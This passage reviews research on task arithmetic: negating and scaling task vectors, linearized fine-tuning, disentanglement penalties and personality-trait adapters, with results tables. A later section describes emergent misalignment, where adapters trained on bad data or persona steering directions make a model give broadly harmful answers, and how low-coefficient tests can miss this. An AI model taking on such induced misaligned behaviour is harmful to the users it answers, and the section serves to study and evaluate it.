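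Training in the tangent space recovered most of the accuracy that the approximation had lost. By the same rough calculation as before, linearized fine-tunes reach about 95% for ViT-L/14 and 90% for ViT-B/32, at most a few points below ordinary ones. Linearization can lower accuracy by more than this. With a vision model pre-trained on labeled ImageNet photographs instead of CLIP's image–text pairs, adding linearized task vectors gave 41.8%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary ones, because the linearized model had not learned the individual tasks well enough.

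Even here, the final scores are not exactly linear in α. The image encoder's output vector changes in proportion to α, but CLIP rescales that vector to unit length before comparing it with the text. This rescaling cannot change which class ranks first.

### What linearization did for forgetting

To test negation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted each task vector from the original CLIP model and used ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, as the control task. They tried coefficients up to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each task, they kept the coefficient that gave the lowest accuracy on that task while preserving at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

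The original ViT-L/14 averaged 64.4% on the eight target tasks. Subtracting ordinary task vectors reduced this to 18.0%, subtracting the same vectors inside the first-order approximation reduced it to 12.1%, and subtracting vectors trained in the tangent space reduced it to 7.9%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.5%, 71.8% and 72.5% respectively. These three figures are similar because the selection rule allowed nothing below about 71.7% and each method came close to that limit. Tangent-space vectors therefore produced the most forgetting on the target tasks for a similar loss on ImageNet. Their advantage was larger for ViT-B/32, where target accuracy was 24.0% after subtracting ordinary vectors and 10.9% after subtracting tangent-space vectors.

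At 12.1%, the approximation forgot the tasks better than the real network did, although it was much worse at performing them. This is possible because negation only needs a direction that hurts performance on the target task when reversed and does little else. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues credit the approximation's better disentanglement. Another possible contribution is that the approximation's encoder output has no even terms, which could otherwise offset part of the effect of subtraction. The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations because it reports only accuracy, at one selected coefficient per task.

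An untrained ViT-L/14 averages about 5% on these datasets, so 7.9% is close to guessing. The subtraction removed most of the measured accuracy that the original model had before fine-tuning, so it did much more than undo a fine-tune.

### Why other tasks can still suffer

Suppose the outputs are exactly linear in α. On any input x, from any task, the edit changes the output by

α(τ·∇f(x; θ₀))

This expression has no term for the task the vector came from. The model's output on a control input stays the same only if τ is perpendicular to the gradient at that input, and linearity does not guarantee this. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) state the condition as a lemma in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. Under the first-order approximation, one task vector does not affect another task if and only if its dot product with the gradient is zero on all of the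 other task's inputs.

If the product for a logit is 3 on a target input and 0.4 on a control input, the two logits change by −3 and −0.4 at α = −1, and by −6 and −0.8 at α = −2. The ratio is 7.5 to 1 for any nonzero α, so in a linear model a developer can tune α to change the size of both effects but not to shrink the control effect relative to the target effect. As α becomes more negative, control accuracy may hold steady at first, because a small change in the logits seldom alters the top answer, and then drop once the change exceeds the margin.

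Linearized versions of the randomly initialized ViT-B/32 networks averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, and adding the eight task vectors reduced this to 3.8%. The tasks interfered severely even though the outputs were linear in the coefficients by construction.

In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) define representation drift as the square of this change, averaged over the control task's inputs. The drift is α² times a fixed number, so by this measure subtracting a linearized task vector disturbs other tasks exactly as much as adding it does.

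### Attempts to get better terms

Later methods try either to make linearization cheaper or to make task vectors more nearly perpendicular to everything they should leave alone.

In *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023) linearize only the adapter. They freeze the original weights as usual and replace the model's response to the LoRA factors with its first-order approximation, which avoids most of the computation needed to linearize the full model. This also removes the sign problem of ordinary LoRA adapters. Because B starts at zero, the change in A drops out to first order, and the change in BA is the change in B times the starting value of A. Multiplying all the stored changes by −1 therefore reverses the effect.

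Tang and colleagues merged their adapters and scored each merged model relative to single-task models. On image tasks, with coefficients applied in the usual way, linearized adapters averaged 0.77, ordinary LoRA 0.64 and full fine-tuning 0.69. On language tasks with Flan-T5, a small text model, linearized adapters averaged 0.26, ordinary LoRA 0.21 and full fine-tuning 0.32. The linearized adapters also had a low disentanglement error over a wider range of coefficients. In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues only added adapters, so the case for using this method in negation is indirect.

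TAK, a method from Porrello and colleagues, adds the representation drift to the training loss as a penalty. Computing the drift directly would require the other tasks' data throughout training, so they write the drift as α²τᵀGτ, where G is a matrix that summarizes the gradients on another task's inputs. Someone who holds that task's data can compute G once and share it instead of the data.

G is too large to use directly because it has a row and a column for every weight in the model. The block for a single layer of 768 by 768 weights would have about 348 billion entries. An approximation called KFAC treats layers as independent and replaces each layer's block with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have about 1.2 million entries in total. TAK also adds up the matrices from different tasks, so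 the storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Estimating the matrices for all eight image tasks, from 128 examples each, took about four minutes.

Porrello and colleagues repeated the negation benchmark with ViT-L/14 under the same 95% rule:

| Method | Target accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.1% | 72.4% |
| TaLoS, which trains only weights with low sensitivity across tasks | 10.7% | 73.6% |
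| Linearized fine-tuning | 7.5% | 72.1% |
| Linearized, with a drift penalty computed from other tasks' data (τJp) | 3.7% | 73.0% |
| Linearized, with TAK | 3.5% | 72.6% |

The gain over plain linearized fine-tuning supports the argument about perpendicularity, since the only change was the penalty on disturbing other inputs. The improvement was even clearer with ViT-B/32, where target accuracy fell from 9.3% to 3.4% and ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62.4%, about one percentage point below the original model.

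These scores are slightly below the 5% or so that an untrained network gets. Uneven class sizes might explain that. But a model that scores well below chance still has information about the right answer, because it needs that information to avoid choosing it. The lowest possible score is therefore a doubtful target for removal. The equivalent for sycophancy would be a model that disagrees with users more often than the facts justify.

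Liu and colleagues propose that disentanglement arises when a model uses different internal features for different tasks, and they prove that this would also make the corresponding columns of its weight matrices perpendicular. As evidence, they show that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model cluster tightly around 90°. This is weak support, because random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and randomly initialized networks are not disentangled.

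Their method, OrthoReg, penalizes each layer's weight change ΔW by the squared size of ΔWᵀΔW − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. It addresses other tasks less directly than TAK does, since it applies to columns within one task vector. The proof that it reduces interference relies on the approximations that a task's gradients point roughly along its own task vector and that regularizing the columns within each vector tends to make different vectors perpendicular. Measured similarities between task vectors did fall.

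On ViT-L/14, the OrthoReg penalty lowered target accuracy after negation from 18.09% to 16.33% for ordinary fine-tuning, from 24.85% to 14.67% when only the attention layers were trained, and from 22.17% to 13.94% with LoRA on those layers. Linearized fine-tuning stayed at 8.36% with the penalty, although on the mid-sized ViT-B/16 the penalty lowered it from 9.33% to 7.49%.

The two large gains came with an extra loss of 1.0 and 1.4 points of ImageNet accuracy. Without OrthoReg, those two methods had kept accuracy at 76.42% and 75.81%, well above the minimum of about 73.6% that the rule allowed. If the search stopped at a coefficient of 1, as it did in the paper's addition tests, a larger coefficient might have produced more forgetting without new training. OrthoReg pushes every column toward length 1, which can lengthen a small task vector, so some of its benefit could come just from making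 a larger change to the weights.

### When negation provably works

All of this theory relies on the first-order approximation, which does not hold for real fine-tuning. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that tried to unlearn rudeness) proves results for a transformer that keeps its nonlinear parts, but only in a very simple setting. The network has one layer and one attention head, and each input is a collection of tokens. A task has a characteristic token pattern, μ, and the correct label depends on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, is more common in the input. Other tokens do not affect the label.

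The relation between two tasks is then a single number, ρ = μ₁·μ₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. Tasks are aligned if ρ is positive, contradictory if it is negative and irrelevant to each other if it is zero. The theorem on negation gives values of α for which the model θ₀ + τ₁ + ατ₂ does well on task 1 and badly on task 2. For irrelevant tasks, any α of zero or below works. For contradictory tasks, a range of negative coefficients works, with a lower limit on the order of −1/ρ². For aligned tasks, the guarantee covers no negative coefficients, only small non-negative ones, and only if the alignment is not too strong. The bound on task 1's error also grows in proportion to |α|, so the guarantee weakens as |α| increases, even for irrelevant and contradictory tasks.

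The theorem guarantees that subtraction will not accidentally teach the model an irrelevant task, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it removes an ability the model already has. For irrelevant tasks, the permitted range includes α = 0, where nothing has been subtracted and the model fails at task 2 because it never learned it.

The first experiment has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones in images where the digits were red or green. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even ones were green. In task 2, they varied the link between color and parity to make the tasks irrelevant, aligned or contradictory. They then searched for the coefficient that best preserved performance on task 1 while destroying it on task 2. The last column below gives the calculated scores on both tasks for a classifier that looks only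 at color.

| Relation of the tasks | Measured correlation | Best α | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy | Color alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.164 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% | 95% and 50% |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 95% and 90% |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 95% and 5% |

The match is close in every row. In the aligned case the best coefficient is zero, so that row describes the task 1 fine-tune alone, which already behaves almost like a color detector. It would probably have scored near 50% and 5% on the other two versions of task 2 with little or no help from subtraction. The 5% accuracy is below chance but doesn't reflect any loss of information, because reversing the model's answers would make it 95% accurate.

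Their test on a language model is more informative. They trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. Separately, they fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the model trained on all three books. They measured the effect with Rouge-L, which scores how much of the original wording the model reproduces in order.

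Subtracting the fine-tune on the first Harry Potter book (α = −1) lowered the Rouge-L score by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With rank-32 LoRA adapters, the scores fell by 36%, 24% and 14%. The second Harry Potter book fell more than *Pride and Prejudice* in both cases, and its measured correlation with the first book was also higher (0.498 versus 0.239). The experiment did not measure writing quality, so part of each drop could come from general damage to the model's writing.

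*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) offers more recent support for the linear explanation in language models. It proves that a sufficiently wide transformer fine-tunes almost linearly, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. Its negation result subtracts τ from the fine-tuned weights, which restores the original model, and shows that the original model does worse on the new task than the fine-tuned one. The result therefore does not cover negative coefficients.

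Real models also may not meet the theory's assumption that pre-training leaves the weights close to their random starting point, where the tangent kernel hardly changes. If that were true of CLIP, pre-training could not have created the separation between tasks that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found in the pre-trained kernel but mostly not in the random one. Sun and Raskutti got good results from adding pairs of task vectors in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, but merging can succeed without linearity.

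### From tasks to traits

None of these papers tests a behavioral trait, and there appears to be no published test of linearized fine-tuning on sycophancy or any similar trait. The language experiments cover sentiment, question answering, inference between sentences and the memorized text of novels. Porrello and colleagues, whose negation results on images are the best, tested only addition on their language model.

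The gap matters because the definition of weight disentanglement assumes that different tasks have different inputs, as car and handwritten-digit classification do. Sycophancy can appear in almost any conversation, including those in which a developer wants the model to stay knowledgeable and polite. For example, a prompt in which the user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney tests both sycophancy and geography. A task vector that acted only on such prompts would be perfectly disentangled from every other task, but it could still replace the sycophantic agreement with another wrong answer or a refusal. Traits have to be separated from other behaviors on the same input, and neither the disentanglement error nor an ImageNet control measures this.

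The results for aligned tasks are another reason for caution about negating sycophancy. If training for helpfulness is one source of sycophancy, the two probably depend on some of the same features. Li and colleagues' simple model gives no guarantee for any negative coefficient when tasks are aligned, and in their experiment with novels, performance fell most on the related book. These papers do not address whether sycophancy and helpfulness are as closely aligned as two Harry Potter books.

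Linearizing a language model would not make every measure of a trait linear. Linear logits give linear log-odds for a choice between two single tokens, but not between two longer answers. Once the answers differ, the model computes the next token's probabilities from different preceding text, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel. Sampling is another source of nonlinearity, because an early change in wording affects everything that follows.

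A linearized model could still be useful as an experimental comparison. Researchers could train an ordinary adapter and a linearized one on the same sycophancy data, then measure single-token log-odds at matching positive and negative coefficients. The linearized adapter's log-odds must change by equal and opposite amounts at opposite coefficients, so any even part in the ordinary adapter's response would have to come from curvature in the network.

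## How traits respond to a larger or smaller coefficient

Most measured dose–response curves for traits concern personality. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) studied the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once toward the high end and once toward the low end of each trait, using 10,000 example dialogues each time. They then subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get ten task vectors, and added each vector to the original model at 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, producing 200 edited models.

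Each model answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings. Trait scores correlated with the coefficient α at above 0.9, and Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Traits kept getting stronger past α = 1, and the models followed instructions about equally well at every coefficient. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly.

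The Agreeableness range combines two task vectors. Scores below the original model's 4.24 came from adding the low-agreeableness vector, and scores above it came from adding the high-agreeableness vector. Sun and colleagues' graphs put the low vectors to the left of zero, so they look like sweeps through negative coefficients, but every coefficient in them is positive. (They tested subtraction separately, and the next section covers it.)

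### How straight the curves are

A trait score can have a correlation above 0.9 with the coefficient α even when the relationship is far from a straight line. If the score rises steadily until α = 1.2 and then stays flat, the correlation over the 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 is still 0.93. If it stays flat up to α = 1 and then jumps to its maximum, the correlation is 0.87. Combining the low and high vectors in one graph hides departures from a straight line even more. A trait that grows steadily out to α = 1 on each side and then levels off has a correlation of 0.97.

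The scores at α = 1 allow a better check. If the response were linear, the change at α = 2 would be twice the change at α = 1:

| Trait | Original | High vector, α = 1 | High vector, line extended to α = 2 | Low vector, α = 1 | Low vector, line extended to α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 5.76 | 2.06 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 6.13 | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 6.16 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
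| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 5.14 | 1.33 | −1.58 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 6.19 | 2.20 | 1.83 |

Eight of the ten predictions fall outside the 1-to-5 scale, so in those cases the score must change less between α = 1 and α = 2 than it did between 0 and 1. The low Agreeableness vector lowered the score by 2.91 points at α = 1. No reported score fell below about 1.1, so the rest of the sweep can have lowered it by only about another 0.2.

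Some of this flattening comes from the limits of the scoring scale rather than from the model. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goals. At α = 2, it called the reader a pawn and promised to discard them like trash. The second answer is clearly nastier, but the first was already near the bottom of the scale. Xu and colleagues measured log-odds, which have no floor or ceiling, and still found a straight line only at small coefficients. The curves therefore probably bend because of both the scale and the model.

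Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, looked at the shape of the curves more directly. They chose five attributes of style (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor) and trained two LoRA adapters per attribute on Llama-2-7B, one for each extreme. They then blended the two:

θ = θ₀ + ατ₊ + (1 − α)τ₋

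Each blend generated 3,000 continuations of story prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation had the attribute. Between α = 0 and α = 1, the average probability rose linearly for politeness, formality and simplicity. For sentiment and humor, it leveled off at one or both ends.

These scores are probabilities, so if their log-odds changed linearly with the coefficient, the scores would follow an S-curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flat near the ends. All five results could therefore come from the same kind of curve, measured over different parts of its range.

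Their α also means something different from the coefficient of a single task vector. Let c be half the sum of τ₊ and τ₋, and d half their difference. The blend is then

θ = θ₀ + c + (2α − 1)d

Blending two fine-tunes keeps whatever they have in common, c, at full strength and changes only the difference between them, whereas scaling a single task vector changes both parts. Blending is therefore the cleaner way to vary a trait, but it never reproduces the original model unless c is zero, since the blended model still contains all of c at α = 0.5.

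### Where larger coefficients stop working

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also tested values of α beyond the two endpoints. For many attributes, the trend continued up to about α = 2 and down to about α = −1, where the blend is twice one adapter minus the other. Outside that range, the scores changed unpredictably, probably because the text was breaking down, as perplexity also rose sharply.

The number of edited layers seems to affect how large a coefficient can get before perplexity rises sharply. The jump in perplexity to 219 at a coefficient of 3 in *LARA* came from a version that modified six layers. A version that modified one layer fit the training text slightly less well at its normal strength, with a perplexity of 1.96 instead of 1.71, but got worse only gradually when amplified. Between 0 and 1, the perplexity of both versions moved steadily from the original model's to the fine-tune's.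 The toy chain of layers behaved the same way. These results concern the model's stability, not the growth of a trait.

Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, have the widest evidence across models. They trained adapters for the Big Five on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each trait had two adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor. The training went as follows:

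1. They wrote a short "constitution" for each adapter, a first-person description of an assistant high or low in the trait.
2. A teacher model wrote two answers to each prompt, one to prefer and one to reject. Direct preference optimization, a training method that uses such pairs, then raised the probability of the first relative to the second.
3. They fine-tuned the model further on text in which it reflected on itself and held conversations in character.

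The teacher wrote both answers, whereas in the usual recipe the rejected answer comes from the model in training. Baines and colleagues found that this change gave a cleaner direction with less correlation between traits. This makes sense, because answers from two different models also differ in style and ability, and the adapter can learn those differences along with the trait. Some effects unrelated to the traits remained even with a single teacher, since a control adapter trained with instructions to leave all five traits alone still changed the model's behavior.

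Each adapter moved its trait "largely monotonically" with the coefficient. This is a weaker claim than linearity, since a monotonic curve can flatten or jump as long as it does not reverse direction. The possible change also depends on where the model starts on the judge's scale, which ran from −4 to 4. The unedited Llama model already scored 2 for openness, so amplification could raise its score by at most 2 points, while suppression could lower it by up to 6. Capability test scores held up at moderate coefficients, and larger models tolerated large coefficients better. The adapters had rank 64, but training at lower ranks, down to rank 1, still produced strong effects on the traits.

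### A project with 134 trait adapters

The project Personality in weight space has repeated some of this work on a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. Its results are unreviewed, and its record includes pages that its author withdrew and a draft with experiments still pending. According to its *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, the project had to regenerate three steering runs that were invalid because the model's reasoning mode was on by default.

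The project trained one adapter for each of 134 adjectives, 100 of them standard markers of the Big Five. It measured behavior by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate answers to 24 prompts from 1 to 7 without being told which edit had produced them. Most of its dose–response results come from directions that combine many adapters. For example, its extraversion axis is the average of the adapters for extraverted adjectives minus the average of those for introverted ones.

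The project scaled each direction by α times a reference length of 0.81, which it took to be the length of one adapter's weight change. An audit found that the calculation left out the adapters' built-in LoRA scale of 2, so the true length is about 1.62. An α of 2 in the project's results therefore corresponds to the length of one adapter's weight change, and an α of 1 to half that length. The unpublished *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* still describes α as if one unit were one adapter.

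At one adapter length, the positive doses raised the matching score by 1.5 points for both warmth and arousal, 1.1 for imagination, 0.7 for competence and 0.2 for fearful withdrawal. The project extracted these five factors from the adapters, and they correspond only loosely to the Big Five. For competence, a fitted line overstates the gain. Personality in weight space reports a slope of about 1.02 points per unit of α, which predicts a rise of 2.0 at α = 2, but the score rose by only 0.7. The slope is steep because the opposite dose lowered the score by 3.5. The unedited model already scored about 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness, so a rise of 2.0 was impossible.

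The project stopped its additivity test at one adapter length because, at twice that, the model repeated itself verbatim on most prompts. Sun and colleagues saw no such breakdown at α = 2. The Qwen model is smaller, which may be part of the reason. Another reason is that an averaged axis is more concentrated on the trait than a single adapter is, because subtracting one group of adapters from the other cancels much of what they share. At one adapter length, the agreeableness axis closed 71% of the gap between the unedited model's score and the top of the scale, while the ten adapters for agreeable adjectives closed 54% on average.

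To compare its results more closely with those of Baines and colleagues, the project also trained ten adapters from their constitutions. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports that eight of the ten moved their target trait more than any other, and in the intended direction. The extraversion amplifier closed 64% of the gap to the top of the scale, while the emotional stability amplifier closed only 10%. The extraversion amplifier also closed 39% of the gap for agreeableness, so even an adapter that works can have a large effect on another trait.

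Measuring a change as a percentage of the room left on the scale makes amplifiers easier to compare when traits start at different levels, but it distorts comparisons between increases and decreases. The conscientiousness amplifier gained 35%, which is about half a point because the model started at 5.59. A half-point fall from the same score would count as only 11%, so a symmetrical effect would look three times as strong upward as downward.

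Sun and colleagues' interviews measured how a model describes itself, which may not match how it treats users. When the project gave the Big Five Inventory to 100 of its adapters and compared the results with the judge's ratings of their behavior, the correlation was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. The comparison is not quite fair to Sun and colleagues, because the project asked for numerical ratings and its base model tended to agree with any statement it was given. Sun and colleagues asked for answers in ordinary language, though their prompt also told the model to imagine it was a real person. Their curves are good evidence that self-description scales with α, but weaker evidence that behavior in ordinary conversations does.

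### Adding several traits at once

Baines and colleagues found that the effects of their adapters roughly added up when combined, as linear effects would. In one example on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added a conscientiousness suppressor to an extraversion amplifier. The resulting model was about as low in conscientiousness as with the suppressor alone and about as high in extraversion as with the amplifier alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

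*Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*, a page in the record of the 134-adapter project, reports that the effect of steering along several axes at once was not the sum of their separate effects. The project steered along each of its five axes separately and recorded the change in all five judged scores. It then steered along ten mixtures of two or three axes and compared the results with predictions made by summing the separate changes. The median gap between the observed and predicted profiles was 53% of the predicted change, and about 2.5 times the judge's measured noise.

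The test may account for part of the gap. The project scaled the mixtures to the same total coefficient length as the single axes, so that the mixtures would not be larger edits. Each axis in an equal mixture of two therefore has a coefficient of 1/√2, or 71% of full strength. The formula on the page adds the full effects of both axes. If the analysis did not also scale those effects down, a perfectly additive model would fall 29% short of the prediction.

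The noise comparison is also too strict. The project estimated noise at 0.317 from repeated scores of the unedited model, and the median gap was 0.777. But each gap combines at least three noisy scores, one for the mixture and one for each axis. If their errors are independent and similar in size, noise alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the scaling. The observed gap would then be about 1.4 to 1.7 times the gap expected from noise.

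Comparing the gap at different values of α provides a further check on its cause. A gap caused by second-order curvature grows with α², while the predicted effect grows with α, so the gap as a share of the effect should double when α doubles. Noise stays the same size, so its share should halve. In the project's results, the median share fell slightly, from 60% at α = ±1 to 51% at α = ±2, which looks more like a mixture of noise and a constant shortfall than like curvature.

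The prediction failed badly for one mixture, extraversion minus conscientiousness, where it missed by more than the whole predicted effect at three of the four doses, including the two largest. The only other subtractive mixture, agreeableness minus intellect, missed by 47% to 72%, which is in line with many of the other mixtures. This weakens the project's interpretation of the first result as a sign that opposing mixtures fail where reinforcing ones work.

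Extraversion minus conscientiousness is also the combination that worked in the example from Baines and colleagues, but that example used different models and edits and a different standard for success. It succeeds if each adapter still controls its own trait, while the project's test counts errors on all five traits. Both results would be consistent with target traits adding fairly well and side effects not doing so. The project's stricter test is the relevant one for a developer who wants to adjust two traits and leave the rest alone.

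Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. All five vectors had the same coefficient, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. The average correlation between coefficient and trait score was 0.58, compared with about 0.9 for single vectors. They attribute the drop to interference between overlapping vectors. Pairs of vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3, whereas perpendicular vectors would have a similarity of 0.

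A narrower range of coefficients would lower the correlation even without interference. Suppose a trait follows a straight line with constant random scatter and has a correlation of 0.95 over coefficients from −2 to 2, counting low vectors as negative. Restricting the coefficients to the range −0.4 to 0.4 reduces the correlation to about 0.57, because the trait varies less while the scatter stays the same. The drop that Sun and colleagues report is about this size, so their comparison cannot show how much interference there was.

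Thinning out the vectors gave better evidence of interference. DaRE, a merging method, sets a random share of each vector's entries to zero (half of them, in this case) and enlarges the rest to compensate. This raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.65 on Llama and from 0.55 to 0.61 on Qwen, over the same range of coefficients. Overlap between vectors therefore seems to lower the correlation moderately.

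Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found little interference between most of their style attributes when they averaged several adapters. Their mixing weights always added to 1, so raising one adapter's weight lowered the weight of the others, and the total edit never became large. Even so, humor and formality scores sometimes rose when other adapters had most of the weight.

The total size of the edit also affects general ability. Sun and colleagues saw instruction-following decline when the five coefficients added up to more than 2. Baines and colleagues combined five adapters at random coefficients on the same Llama model, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also became likely to fall once the total passed about 2, though some combinations did better than others. The overlap between Sun and colleagues' vectors suggests one reason the sum matters. The parts that differ between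 traits point in different directions and partly cancel, but the part all the vectors share adds up in full, so five vectors at 0.4 contain as much of it as one vector at 2.

### Aiming for a particular strength

Making a model 70% extraverted, for example, requires working backward from the dose–response curve. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) do this by mixing several adapters instead of scaling one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B toward each pole of the Myers–Briggs personality types and saved the adapter after every training step. They scored each saved adapter on a questionnaire, discarded those from unstable stretches of training, and kept a set with evenly spaced scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to choose mixing weights for any requested strength, with a higher reward the closer the mixed adapter came to the target.

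They compared this with a scaled personality vector, the method of Sun and colleagues, and with simply using the saved adapter whose score was nearest to the target. Errors are in percentage points of trait strength, averaged over eight poles:

| Method on Qwen3-14B | Average error | Correlation of requested and actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a percentage in the prompt (better of two methods) | 23.3 | 0.08 |
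| Scaled personality vector | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Nearest saved adapter | 10.2 | 0.69 |
| Fusian | 6.8 | 0.88 |

Scaling the vector worked well for Thinking and Feeling, with a correlation of 0.84 for each. For Intuition the correlation was −0.15, so a larger coefficient did not reliably produce more of the trait. Fusian reached 0.79 for Intuition.

These correlations are not comparable with the correlation above 0.9 from Sun and colleagues, who compared the trait score with the coefficient rather than with a requested strength. The score can correlate highly with the coefficient and still miss the requested strength if the relationship is curved and the user chooses coefficients as though it were linear. Measuring the curve first and looking up the coefficient for each target would fix that, as long as the score never reverses direction as the coefficient increases. Chen and Pan's results therefore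 show that scaling by hand is imprecise, but they are weaker evidence that no single coefficient could have reached the target, except perhaps for Intuition.

Their measure of trait strength adds some nonlinearity of its own. Each answer scores up to two points for one pole or the other, neutral answers score zero, and the trait's strength is its share of all the points. A model that answered 49 of the 50 questions neutrally and leaned slightly toward extraversion on the other would count as 100% extraverted. When most answers are close to neutral, a small change in the weights could change this percentage a lot.

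Fusian also has no equivalent of α = 2. Its mixing weights are positive and add up to 1, so every mixture lies between the saved adapters. The model probably still works in that range, but Fusian's results don't show what happens when a trait is amplified beyond its fine-tune.

### Misalignment adapters, and training time as a different axis

Chen and Pan's saved adapters show how a trait develops over training, not how it responds to a coefficient. The weight change shifts in direction as well as length during training, so an early adapter is not a scaled-down copy of the final one. Scaling the final adapter moves the weights along a straight line that training probably never followed. A trait that appeared suddenly during training could therefore still grow smoothly with α, if the weights moved quickly at that point, and one that developed slowly could have a sharp threshold in α.

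The distinction matters most for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. If the behavior appeared only above some threshold in α, a model with the adapter scaled below that threshold could look safe but become dangerous after a small increase in α.

Very small adapters make the question easier to analyze. A rank-1 adapter has a single column b and a single row a. When a layer receives the state h, the adapter at coefficient α adds

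αs(a·h)b

to the layer's output. The direction b is always the same, and the amount depends on how well the state matches a. Rescaling a rank-1 adapter in one layer is therefore a form of activation steering with a dose that varies by input, and steering experiments are a reasonable guide to what it would do.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read identical answers after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, then extracted the main directions in which its internal states differed. Adding these directions to the unmodified model at five increasing strengths made 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of its answers broadly misaligned, while at least 98% remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.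 At the next strength, much of the text became incoherent, but 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

The lower half of an ordinary S-curve also stays near zero and then climbs quickly, so a rate of misaligned answers that rises this way is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Because the rate starts slowly, a test at low coefficients could find almost no misaligned answers even if a coefficient a few times larger would produce many. A misalignment adapter that spans many layers might respond differently.

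Nadaf trained four misalignment adapters, each on bad data from a different domain, and measured how much they raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, both individually and added together. The sum of all four raised it by 115.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is less than three of the adapters each did individually. His figures imply that a typical single adapter raised it by about 118 nats, so the sum would have raised it by around 470 if the effects were perfectly additive.

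However, much of that measure has little to do with misalignment. Training a model on all four kinds of bad data together raised it by 128.2 nats, and 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned. Training a model on harmless data from four domains raised it almost as much, by 115.2 nats, but only 1.0% of that model's answers were misaligned. When the four adapters were summed, the measure may have leveled off mainly in the part that both harmless and bad data raise.

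## Subtracting a task vector: does the trait reverse?

Most evidence on scaling traits comes from positive coefficients. Negative coefficients have been used for longer, because Ilharco and colleagues introduced subtraction along with the task vector, as a way to make models forget. They tried it on image classifiers and on toxic text, but did not set out to test whether subtraction mirrors addition.

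### Forgetting in image classifiers

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted eight CLIP task vectors, one at a time, under the 95% rule for ImageNet accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues later used the same rule for linearized fine-tuning.

They compared this with adding a random vector of the same length as the task vector in every layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains on the task's examples but adjusts the weights to increase the error. The results for the largest model, ViT-L/14, were:

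| Model | Average target accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The task vector and the random vector both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but the task vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9. Forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size.

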